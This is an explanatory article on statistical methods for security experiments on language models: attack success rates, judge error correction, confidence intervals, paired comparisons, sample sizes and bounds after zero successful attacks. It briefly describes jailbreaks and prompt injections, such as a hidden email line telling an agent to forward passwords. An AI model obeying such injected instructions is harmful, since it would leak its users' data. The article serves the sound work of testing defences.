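# Sample sizes, corrections for multiple comparisons and stability checks in security experiments on language models

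## What does a security experiment on a language model measure, and why is the result uncertain?

In a security experiment on a language model, researchers attack the model and count how often the attack works. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text in response to text. Many companies now connect them to email, files and web browsers so that they can work as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps. Two types of attack are common. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, such as writing malware. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as a line in an email telling an agent to forward the user's passwords. Researchers use the success counts to compare models, rank attacks and decide whether a defence is worth installing.

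The usual result is a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and 66 of them reported an ASR. The rate depends on the attacks and the judge as well as the model, and it often changes when the same experiment is repeated.

### From attack case to success rate

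In a security experiment, researchers test a model or agent against a set of attack cases. For an agent, a case typically pairs an ordinary user task, such as summarising the day's invoices, with one injected instruction, such as sending those invoices to an outside address. One execution of a case is a trial, and one pass over the whole set is a run. To test a defence, such as a filter that strips suspicious instructions from incoming documents, researchers execute the cases with the defence on and with it off. Each setting is one arm of the comparison.

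After every trial, a judge decides whether the attack achieved its goal. The judge can be a person, another language model or a short program. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), an attack succeeds if the agent executes the attacker's target action. Fixed check functions in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, verify this. A success scores one and a failure zero, and the ASR is the mean score. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), which tests injections against models that write industrial compliance documents, reports 1,953 successes in 3,000 injection trials, an ASR of 65.1%.

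Some experiments include a condition with no attack, because a model occasionally meets the attacker's goal anyway. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for injections into long texts, one model did so in 2% of email summaries with no injected prompt.

In an invented experiment, researchers run each of 100 attack cases five times without a defence and five times with it, which makes 500 trials per arm. The attack succeeds in 150 trials without the defence (30%) and 100 with it (20%). Does the drop of 10 percentage points mean the defence works?

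### What chance does to the rate

The result depends partly on luck. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions, from prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. The 100 attack cases are a sample of all the cases the researchers might have written, and an equally good set of 100 could have contained more easy ones. The model also picks its words partly at random, so a case that fails in one run may succeed in the next. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that some jailbreak prompts pass a single evaluation only by chance, and that the ASR can drop sharply when a prompt must pass more than one.

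Running the same hundred cases more times averages out the randomness in the output, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of cases. Trials of one case also tend to resemble each other, so 500 trials spread over 100 cases carry less information than 500 separate cases would. A researcher who claims that the defence works against prompt injection in general has to account for the choice of cases, while a company that only wants to know whether a patch stops these hundred known attacks can ignore it.

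Statisticians describe the effect of luck on a measured rate with a confidence interval. This is a range around the rate, computed by a method that produces ranges containing the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. For one run of the undefended arm, with 30 successes in 100 trials, the simplest textbook formula gives a range from 21% to 39%. The 95% applies to the method over many experiments, so it is not the probability that this particular range contains the true rate.

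The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the defence did nothing. With one run per arm and 30 successes against 20, a standard test for two separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.10. Researchers fix a significance level beforehand, usually 5%, and call a difference significant if the p-value falls below it. This level is the rate of false positives they accept when there is no effect. A p-value of 0.10 is therefore not significant at the usual level, but this does not mean that the defence is useless, or that there is a 10% chance that it is useless.

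Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size, if the effect exists. If the defence lowers the true rate from 30% to 20%, an experiment with 100 single trials per arm and the same test has a power of a little under 40%, so it is more likely to miss the effect than to detect it.

The test just used treats the two arms as unrelated groups, which discards information. Wang explains this with exams. If one model scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, the second may have had easier questions. If both took the same exam, the 10-point gap is better evidence of a real difference between them. An unpaired comparison uses only the two totals, while a paired comparison uses each case's result in both arms.

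In the invented experiment the arms share their cases, so pairing is possible. Suppose again that each arm is run once, and that the 20 attacks that beat the defence are all among the 30 that worked without it. The defence then stopped ten attacks and let no new one through. Ten changes in the same direction are unlikely to be luck, and a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.002. The totals would be the same if the defence stopped 25 attacks while 15 others newly succeeded, but the paired p-value would then be about 0.15. The unpaired test gives 0.10 in both cases. Wang reports that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to reach significance. Pairing lowers that to about 8 points, and pairing plus averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

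### Test software and judge errors

These tools all deal with chance and don't account for errors that push every trial in the same direction. Such errors can arise in the software around the model. Wang lists prompt formatting and answer extraction among the choices that move a score. The rule for converting a judge's grade into a yes or no also moves it. Wan and colleagues had a judge grade responses for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Counting grades of 3 and above as successes gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only the top grade gave 1.3% from the same set of grades.

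The judge makes mistakes of its own. It can miss a real success (a false negative) or count a failure as a success (a false positive). Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out the standard formula for the result:

measured rate = (share of successes the judge recognises × true rate) + (share of failures it miscounts × (1 − true rate))

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a 10% false negative rate and a 30% false positive rate. Suppose the true success rates in the invented experiment are 30% in the undefended arm and 20% in the defended arm. For every 100 attempts in the undefended arm, this judge correctly counts 27 of the 30 successes and wrongly counts 21 of the 70 failures as successes, so it reports 48%. In the defended arm, it counts 18 of the 20 successes and 24 of the 80 failures, so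 it reports 42%. Both reported rates are far too high, and the gap between the arms has shrunk from 10 points to 6. Such errors inflate low rates and deflate high ones, and for this judge the change from one to the other happens at a true rate of 75%.

The same formula works with measured error rates. Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 responses to a jailbreak attack. A human annotator had labelled 48 of the responses as successes. The table applies the error rates of three of these judges to the invented experiment. Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier are models that other researchers built to detect harmful output, and OpenAI Moderation is a commercial filter. The gaps are calculated from unrounded figures.

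| Judge | Successes missed | Failures miscounted | Measured rate, no defence | Measured rate, defence | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 0% | 0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 2.0% | 29.5% | 20.4% | 9.2 |
| HarmBench classifier | 44% | 0.6% | 17.3% | 11.7% | 5.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 73% | 4.5% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 2.3 |

One annotator labelled the responses, which came from two small, older models, so the table illustrates the arithmetic and does not rank the products. It also makes Llama Guard 3 look somewhat better than it is. When real successes are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make false alarms a large share of the successes counted. In the original data, 20 of the 65 successes that Llama Guard 3 counted were false alarms.

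The accuracy of automatic judges depends a good deal on what they have to decide. Crude ones can fail almost completely. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A check for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 attempts, and a language model with written criteria counted 4. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four specialised judges with more than 6,000 human labels and finds that their accuracy is close to chance. That result applies to hard cases, however, because the labellers saw only responses that another automatic judge had flagged, which left out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right.

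Model judges seem to be more accurate in agent experiments, probably because it is easier to tell whether an agent sent a file than whether a paragraph is harmful. In *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, human reviewers checked 100 execution records and agreed with the model judge on 96. The other four were false positives.

If the judge's error rates are known, the true success rate can be calculated from the measured one. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the measured rate, then divides the result by the difference between the share of successes recognised and the false-positive rate. For the 48% above, that is 0.18 divided by 0.60, which gives the true rate of 30%. The correction assumes that the judge errs equally often in both arms, and it can mislead when that is false.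 Fiedler gives an example from outside security. On a set of biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. In one judge's raw verdicts, Gemma was 12.7 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Applying the correction with one shared set of error rates for both models widened that false deficit to 33 points. A different method, which used human labels for each model separately, correctly showed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

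### When two success rates are comparable

Before testing whether the difference between two attack success rates (ASRs) is significant, a researcher has to check whether the rates can be meaningfully compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability of success for a defined range of attack goals, under defined conditions and with a defined meaning of success. According to the paper, a comparison is meaningful only if it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities, which it calls conceptual coherence, and each ASR is a valid measurement of its own probability.

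Their analogy is a clinical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. A large enough trial would make the difference statistically significant, but no doctor would accept that difference as evidence for the new drug.

Chouldechova and colleagues find the same mistake in a well-known jailbreak paper from 2023. It reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own method, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, and 0.31 for a rival, GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request. For its own method, the paper drew 392 responses to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and counted a success if that one passed. GCG got one response per request. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98%, so much of the gap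 could come from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings it produces while optimising.

Nguyen and colleagues found that such choices can reverse a ranking. On one model, an attack that rewrites the request beat an attack built on nested fiction by 64% to 32%. After they changed the number of responses allowed to each attack and the way the rewriting attack searched, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%. They tested only 50 requests and did not repeat the whole experiment, so the exact figures are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain an 82-point change in the difference between the two attacks.

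The invented experiment meets the first requirement, since both arms use the same cases with the same number of tries, but it could still fail the second. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example with two systems whose true success rate is 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On one system, the judge recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes; on the other, those rates are 76% and 16%. Although the judge is equally accurate on both, it overcounts successes on the first system and undercounts them on the second, giving measured success rates of 60% and 46%.

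A defence can produce this kind of imbalance because it changes how the model writes. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added an apology to the start of a response, left the rest unchanged, and asked 11 language models which version was safer. The correct answer was a tie, but most of the judges favoured the apologetic version, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. A defence might make the model apologise but still comply, leaving the true attack success rate at 30% in both arms. If the judge recognises 95% of successes without the apology and 65% with it, and never counts a failure as a success, the measured rates are 28.5% and 19.5%.

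A larger sample would not fix a comparison like that. More trials would narrow the intervals around 28.5% and 19.5% and push the p-value towards zero, even though the defence does nothing. It helps to check the judge against human labels separately for each target system and each attack method, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. For the same reason, a test of a defence needs a human-labelled sample from each arm.

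## Which confidence interval should accompany an attack success rate?

An attack success rate needs a confidence interval, and there are several formulas for calculating one. They give nearly the same interval for 30 successes in 100 trials, but for 2 successes in 100, or for a test with only 20 trials, the results can differ enough to change the conclusion. The Wilson interval works well in all of these situations and is the best default.

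All the formulas assume independent trials. When trials share prompts or attack cases, the intervals are too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play strategic games, intervals that accounted for dependence between trials were a median of 4.1 times as wide. The calculations below therefore use one run per arm of the invented experiment, with 30 successes in 100 trials without the defence and 20 in 100 with it.

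### Four intervals for one rate

The textbook interval carries the name of the statistician Abraham Wald. It rests on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell-shaped normal curve. The spread of that curve is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. For a measured rate p from n trials:

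standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Wald interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

The factor 1.96 appears because 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. With 30 successes in 100 trials, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, which gives the earlier range of 21% to 39%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for language model evaluations.

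The Wald formula takes its standard error from the measured rate, which is itself off by an unknown amount. Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this by testing each possible true rate with that rate's own standard error. If the true rate were 21.9%, the standard error would be 4.1 points, and a measured rate of 30% would lie exactly 1.96 standard errors above it. If the true rate were 39.6%, the standard error would be 4.9 points, and 30% would lie exactly 1.96 below. Those two rates are the ends of the interval. In general, with z = 1.96:

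Wilson interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The centre of this interval is slightly closer to 50% than the measured rate, as if the researchers had run about four extra trials and half of them had succeeded. In 1998, Agresti and Coull turned this into a shortcut that adds two successes and two failures before applying the Wald formula. For example, 30 successes in 100 trials become 32 in 104, and the formula then also gives 21.9% to 39.6%.

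The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal curve. For 30 observed successes, its lower end is the true rate at which 30 or more successes would occur in 2.5% of experiments, and its upper end is the rate at which 30 or fewer would. The method guarantees that at least 95% of its intervals contain the true rate, but the intervals are usually wider than necessary.

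A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how likely each possible rate was before the experiment. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, and the interval covers the middle 95% of that distribution. For someone who accepts the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

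| Interval | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 21.0% to 39.0% | 12.2% to 27.8% | −0.7% to 4.7% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 21.9% to 39.6% | 13.3% to 28.9% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 21.2% to 40.0% | 12.7% to 29.2% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 21.9% to 39.6% | 13.4% to 28.9% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

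### Why the Wald interval fails near 0% and 100%

The Wald interval shrinks to a single point when every trial succeeds or every trial fails, as the last two columns of the table show. Its standard error contains the product p × (1 − p), which is zero in both cases. An attack that works in 20 trials out of 20 then appears to have a true success rate of exactly 100%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) gives this as one reason for using Wilson intervals, since many of the rates it reports are close to zero.

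A rate near zero causes a related problem. The Wald interval extends equally far in both directions, so it can run below zero, as it does for one, two or three successes in 100 trials. Cutting it off at zero removes the negative values but leaves the upper end too low, and the upper end is what matters to someone relying on the defence. For 2 successes in 100, the Wald interval stops at 4.7% and the Wilson interval at 7.0%.

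An interval's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true rate, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. Suppose an attack has a true success rate of 5% and researchers try it 20 times. In 36% of such experiments, no attempt succeeds, so the Wald interval contains only zero and misses the true rate. As a result, its actual coverage is about 64%. Experiments with no successes need a separate bound.

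The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same weakness. It draws a new set of trials at random from the observed ones, allowing repeats, calculates the success rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of those rates. If all 20 observed trials were successes, every new set also contains 20 successes, so the interval has zero width.

### How well the intervals perform in simulations

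In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue that evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions should not use the approach Miller recommends, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100% and, for each rate, generated 200 artificial data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials). They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 trials, the 95% Wald intervals missed it 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Bootstrap intervals also contained the true rate too rarely, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the stated level even in small samples.

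Much of this shortfall comes from rates near the ends of the scale. If the true rate is 1%, 37% of experiments with 100 trials see no success at all. At a rate of 30%, the Wald and Wilson intervals differ by less than a percentage point. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the Wald interval is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance whether a sample is large enough and that the better methods are just as easy to apply. For a single rate, the last point is hard to dispute, since the free Python library SciPy calculates a Wilson interval in one line.

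Later work supports them on this point. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared eleven methods on artificial data with true rates from 2% to 98%, and on small random samples from real benchmark results. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals.

| Trials | Wald, artificial data | Wilson, artificial data | Wald, real data | Wilson, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
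| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The standard bootstrap stayed within one point of the Wald interval throughout. The artificial data are a harsh test because seven of the twelve true rates lie within 10 points of 0% or 100%. On the real benchmark results, the Wald interval had almost no shortfall at 100 trials. Security experiments may well resemble the artificial data more closely, since a good defence pushes the attack success rate towards zero.

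These figures are averages. In the worst setting that Arawjo tried, the Wilson interval covered the true rate 90.8% of the time, while Clopper-Pearson never fell below 95%. Clopper-Pearson is therefore the better choice for a researcher who needs guaranteed coverage, although its intervals were about a tenth wider on average. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which proposes a way to catch tampering when a company outsources the training of a model, also tested Wilson intervals. It ran 500 simulated trials for each of 1,134 configurations whose detection probability can be calculated exactly, and the Wilson interval contained the exact value in 1,118 of them.

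A confidence interval with good coverage can still be too wide to be informative when the experiment is very small. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computers, recommends Wilson intervals for as few as three attempts, but three successes in three attempts give an interval from 44% to 100%.

### Intervals for the difference between two rates

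To find out whether a defence works, researchers need an interval for the difference between the two arms. If the arms used separate sets of cases, the standard errors combine like this:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

In the invented experiment, the standard errors are 4.6 and 4.0 points, which combine to 6.1. The 95% interval for the 10-point drop runs from −1.9 to 21.9 points and includes zero, so the data are compatible with no effect. This is consistent with the unpaired p-value of 0.10.

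This formula has the same weakness near 0% and 100% as the Wald interval. Robert Newcombe's method, from 1998, builds the interval from the two Wilson intervals instead. If their lower ends are l₁ and l₂, their upper ends are u₁ and u₂, and d is the measured difference p₁ − p₂:

lower end = d − √((p₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p₂)²)

upper end = d + √((u₁ − p₁)² + (p₂ − l₂)²)

For the invented experiment, this gives an interval of −2.0 to 21.7 points. For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian method that draws thousands of values from each arm's Beta distribution, subtracts them in pairs and takes the middle 95% of the differences. Here it gives almost the same interval. Assuming uniform priors for both arms, the draws also give a probability of about 95% that the defended system has the lower true rate.

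Because both arms use the same cases, a paired interval is often much narrower. Let b be the number of cases in which the attack succeeds only without the defence, and c the number in which it succeeds only with it. The difference is then (b − c)/n, and:

paired standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

If the defence stops ten attacks and lets no new one through, the standard error is 3.0 points and the interval runs from 4.1 to 15.9 points, which excludes zero. If it stops 25 attacks but 15 others newly succeed, the standard error is 6.2 points and the interval runs from −2.2 to 22.2. Pairing narrows the interval only to the extent that the same cases are easy in both arms. The correlation between the arms is 0.76 in the first example and slightly negative in the second. Miller advises researchers to publish this correlation, because readers can calculate the paired interval from it and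 the two separate standard errors.

The paired formula also gives an interval of zero width when the arms agree on every case. Bonett and Price fixed this by adding one case to b, one to c and two to n. Their interval for the ten stopped attacks runs from 3.4 to 16.2 points. Arawjo recommends it over the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, but the evidence for this is modest. On the artificial data, the Bonett-Price interval covered the true difference 97.9% of the time and the Bayesian one 97.4%, with worst cases of 91.7% and 89.0%. The Bayesian method detected real differences somewhat more often, in 24.4% of tests against 20.4%. A stronger reason to choose Bonett-Price is Arawjo's report that the Bayesian method performs worse beyond about 125 cases.

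### Why overlapping intervals do not show that two rates are equal

Two separate intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, though readers often compare them by eye and take an overlap to mean there is none. In the invented experiment, the Wilson intervals are 22% to 40% and 13% to 29%, which overlap by 7 percentage points. If the defence stopped ten attacks and let no new one through, the paired interval still clearly shows an effect.

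Two attack success rates can differ significantly even though their separate 95% intervals overlap, and this can happen even when the arms are unrelated. If both rates have the same standard error, their intervals overlap until the rates are 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. But the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once they are more than 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors apart, because the two rates are unlikely to err far in opposite directions in the same experiment. Any gap between 2.77 and 3.92 standard errors is therefore significant at the 5% level although the separate intervals overlap.

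Two rates can have overlapping confidence intervals even when the interval for their difference excludes zero. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked three models for encryption programs and counted how many compiled. With a prompt that listed requirements, 14 of 60 programs compiled (Wilson interval 14.4% to 35.4%). With a prompt that asked the model to reason first, 4 of 60 compiled (2.6% to 15.9%). These intervals overlap, but the unpaired interval for the 16.7-point difference runs from 4.2 to 29.1 points, which excludes zero.

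*VoLo* (2026), a robotics paper, ran no paired test on several versions of its system because their confidence intervals overlapped heavily. The trials started from matched positions, so a paired test was possible and might have found a difference. The paper does not claim that these versions differ significantly, so it draws no false conclusion. Inferring a difference from a lack of overlap is safer, because the interval for the difference always excludes zero when two separate Wald intervals do not overlap.

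### How many trials give an interval of a chosen width

Researchers can choose the width of an interval before they start. If they want the interval to extend h on either side of the rate, they set h equal to 1.96 standard errors and solve for the number of trials:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / h²

For a rate of 50% and a margin of 5 points, this gives 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or 385 trials after rounding up. At a rate of 10% it gives 139. The product p × (1 − p) is largest at 50%, so 385 trials are enough for any rate at this margin. Because the margin is squared, halving it takes four times as many trials, and a margin of 2.5 points at 50% needs 1,537.

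The formula uses the Wald interval, so it is too optimistic at rates near 0% or 100%. Anglin (2026) calculated the numbers for the Agresti-Coull interval in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. These numbers cover rates from 70% to 95%, but they apply equally to rates from 5% to 30%, because a 95% success rate is a 5% failure rate.

| Expected rate | ±10 points, Wald | ±10 points, Agresti-Coull | ±5 points, Wald | ±5 points, Agresti-Coull |
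|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81 | 78 | 323 | 320 |
| 20% | 62 | 61 | 246 | 245 |
| 10% | 35 | 40 | 139 | 145 |
| 5% | 19 | 31 | 73 | 93 |

A margin of 5 points is of little use if the expected rate is 5%. Anglin calculates that narrowing the margin to 2.5 points raises the number of trials needed at that rate to 314. All these numbers are counts of independent trials, so 77 attack cases run five times each do not count as 385 independent trials.

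The error rates of a judge need intervals too. A judge's miss rate is the share of human-labelled successes that it fails to detect, so only those successes count towards the sample size. Wan and colleagues had only 48 of them among their 1,040 responses, so the Wilson interval for Llama Guard 3's miss rate of 6% runs from 2% to 17%. Measuring a miss rate of about 5% to within 5 points would take 93 human-labelled successes, which would require labelling about 2,000 responses if successes were equally frequent.

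### Common reporting errors

The symbol ± has several meanings, and papers do not always define it. Suppose five runs of the undefended arm give success rates of 27%, 33%, 30%, 28% and 32%. The mean is 30%. The standard deviation, which describes how much single runs differ, is 2.5 points. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of five, or 1.1 points. A 95% interval for the mean extends 3.2 points on either side, because with five runs the standard error is multiplied by 2.78 instead of 1.96. A paper could print "30% ± 2.5", "30% ± 1.1" or "30% ± 3.2" from the same data. A reader who mistakes the standard deviation for the standard error will think the mean is less certain than it is, and one who makes the opposite mistake will think single runs vary less than they do.

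Leaving out the counts is just as common a way to mislead. A rate of 30% may come from 3 successes in 10 trials, with a Wilson interval of 11% to 60%, or from 300 in 1,000, with an interval of 27% to 33%. Miller recommends printing the number of questions next to every result. Counts also let readers find mistakes. Elsayed and colleagues produced 40 programs for each combination of model and encryption method, but one of their tables divides by 60, so it lists GPT-4o's 18 successes on one method as 30% instead of 45%. They also report p-values below 0.001 for every comparison with the prompt that asked for reasoning first, but a standard test on their counts gives about 0.011 for the comparison with the prompt that listed requirements.

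An interval should also come with a statement of what varied between runs. The 3.2-point margin from five runs, for example, does not account for the choice of attack cases. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) tests how models respond to one fictional scenario, with 30 trials for each result. A behaviour that appears in all 30 gets a Wilson interval of 88.6% to 100%. The paper states that its intervals cannot support conclusions about other scenarios, because every trial used the same one.

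## What does a test with no successful attack show?

An attack can have a true success rate above zero even if every attempt in a test fails. In 2026, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, and no prompt injection succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If attacks worked 1% of the time, 27% of experiments with 129 independent trials would record no success. A result like this rules out high success rates, but it is weak evidence about rare failures and about attackers who can try thousands of times.

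### The rule of three

If an attack has a true success rate of p, one trial fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

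James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this rule of three to doctors in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through damage to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

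| Clean result | Rule of three | Exact bound, one-sided | Exact bound, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 15% | 13.9% | 16.8% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| 0 of 520 | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.71% |
| 0 of 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% | 0.18% |

The rule is one-sided and allows a 5% error at the upper end, since the lower end is zero anyway. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper end is higher, about 3.7/n. Either bound is acceptable if the paper states which one it uses. For the 129 browser scenarios, the one-sided bound is 2.3%.

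A Bayesian bound depends heavily on the prior when there are no successes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, reuse an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand in which an X-ray contrast agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients and a new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. A uniform prior gives almost the same bound, but other priors that statisticians also consider neutral push it arbitrarily close to zero. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, it is 0.11%. A security team could base its prior on the attack success rate measured on the previous model version, but a reader who doubts that the two versions are alike has no reason to accept the result.

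Winkler and colleagues also warn that using a cautious bound in a later calculation can make a system look safer. Suppose a judge that never misses a success has raised no false alarms on 100 attacks that humans labelled as failures. Entering the upper bound of 3% as its false-positive rate in the Rogan-Gladen correction would lower a measured attack success rate of 5% to about 2%.

### How strongly a clean result favours a lower rate

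An upper bound does not show how far a clean result should change someone's opinion of a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the true success rate has an elevated value p. Under the other, it is a fraction r of that value. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, because safety reports most often claim a halving. The likelihood ratio divides the probability of a clean result under the first hypothesis by its probability under the second:

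likelihood ratio = ((1 − p) / (1 − r × p))^n

A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near zero strongly favours the lower rate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two candidate attack success rates are 1% and 0.5%, the probability that no attack succeeds on any of the 520 prompts is 0.5% under the first and 7.4% under the second, and the ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.07. If the two rates were considered equally likely beforehand, the probability of the higher one falls from 50% to about 7%. With candidate rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%.

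Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean trials needed to reach a chosen ratio τ:

n = ln τ / ln((1 − p) / (1 − r × p)) ≈ −ln τ / (p × (1 − r))

Kaur derives τ from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as a needless delay needs a ratio of 0.01.

Kaur's second measure is the false-certification probability, (1 − p)^n, which is the chance that a model with a true attack success rate of p passes the test with no successful attack.

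| True rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The chance that a model that passed is unsafe also depends on how likely the higher rate was before the test, so the 59.4% should not be read as that chance.

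Kaur uses both measures to tabulate the claims that a test with no successful attack supports. The entries below are the numbers of independent trials needed for each claim, with r = 0.5.

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds shift twofold towards the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification stays below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
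| Odds shift tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Even if no attack succeeds, we can calculate an upper bound on the attack success rate from any number of trials. At a rate of 1%, AdvBench is large enough to support every claim except the hundredfold shift. These claims are all about a single model, and showing that one model is safer than another takes many more prompts.

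Kaur also calculates a rate below which no feasible benchmark is informative. If at most 100,000 independent trials are feasible, a clean result shifts the odds less than twofold when the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and less than tenfold when it is below about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur argues that a larger benchmark would be the wrong remedy for a danger this rare, but does not claim that any particular danger is. The ceiling of 100,000 trials is an assumption about cost, and a ceiling of a million would lower both rates tenfold.

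A clean result can be stronger evidence than a single success. With 520 prompts and candidate rates of 1% and 0.5%, one success still favours the lower rate by a factor of about seven, because the higher rate would produce about five successes on average. If the lower rate stays at half the higher one, a single success is the stronger evidence only when the higher rate is below about 0.13%. However, a reproducible success proves that the model can produce the harmful output, which no number of clean trials can rule out.

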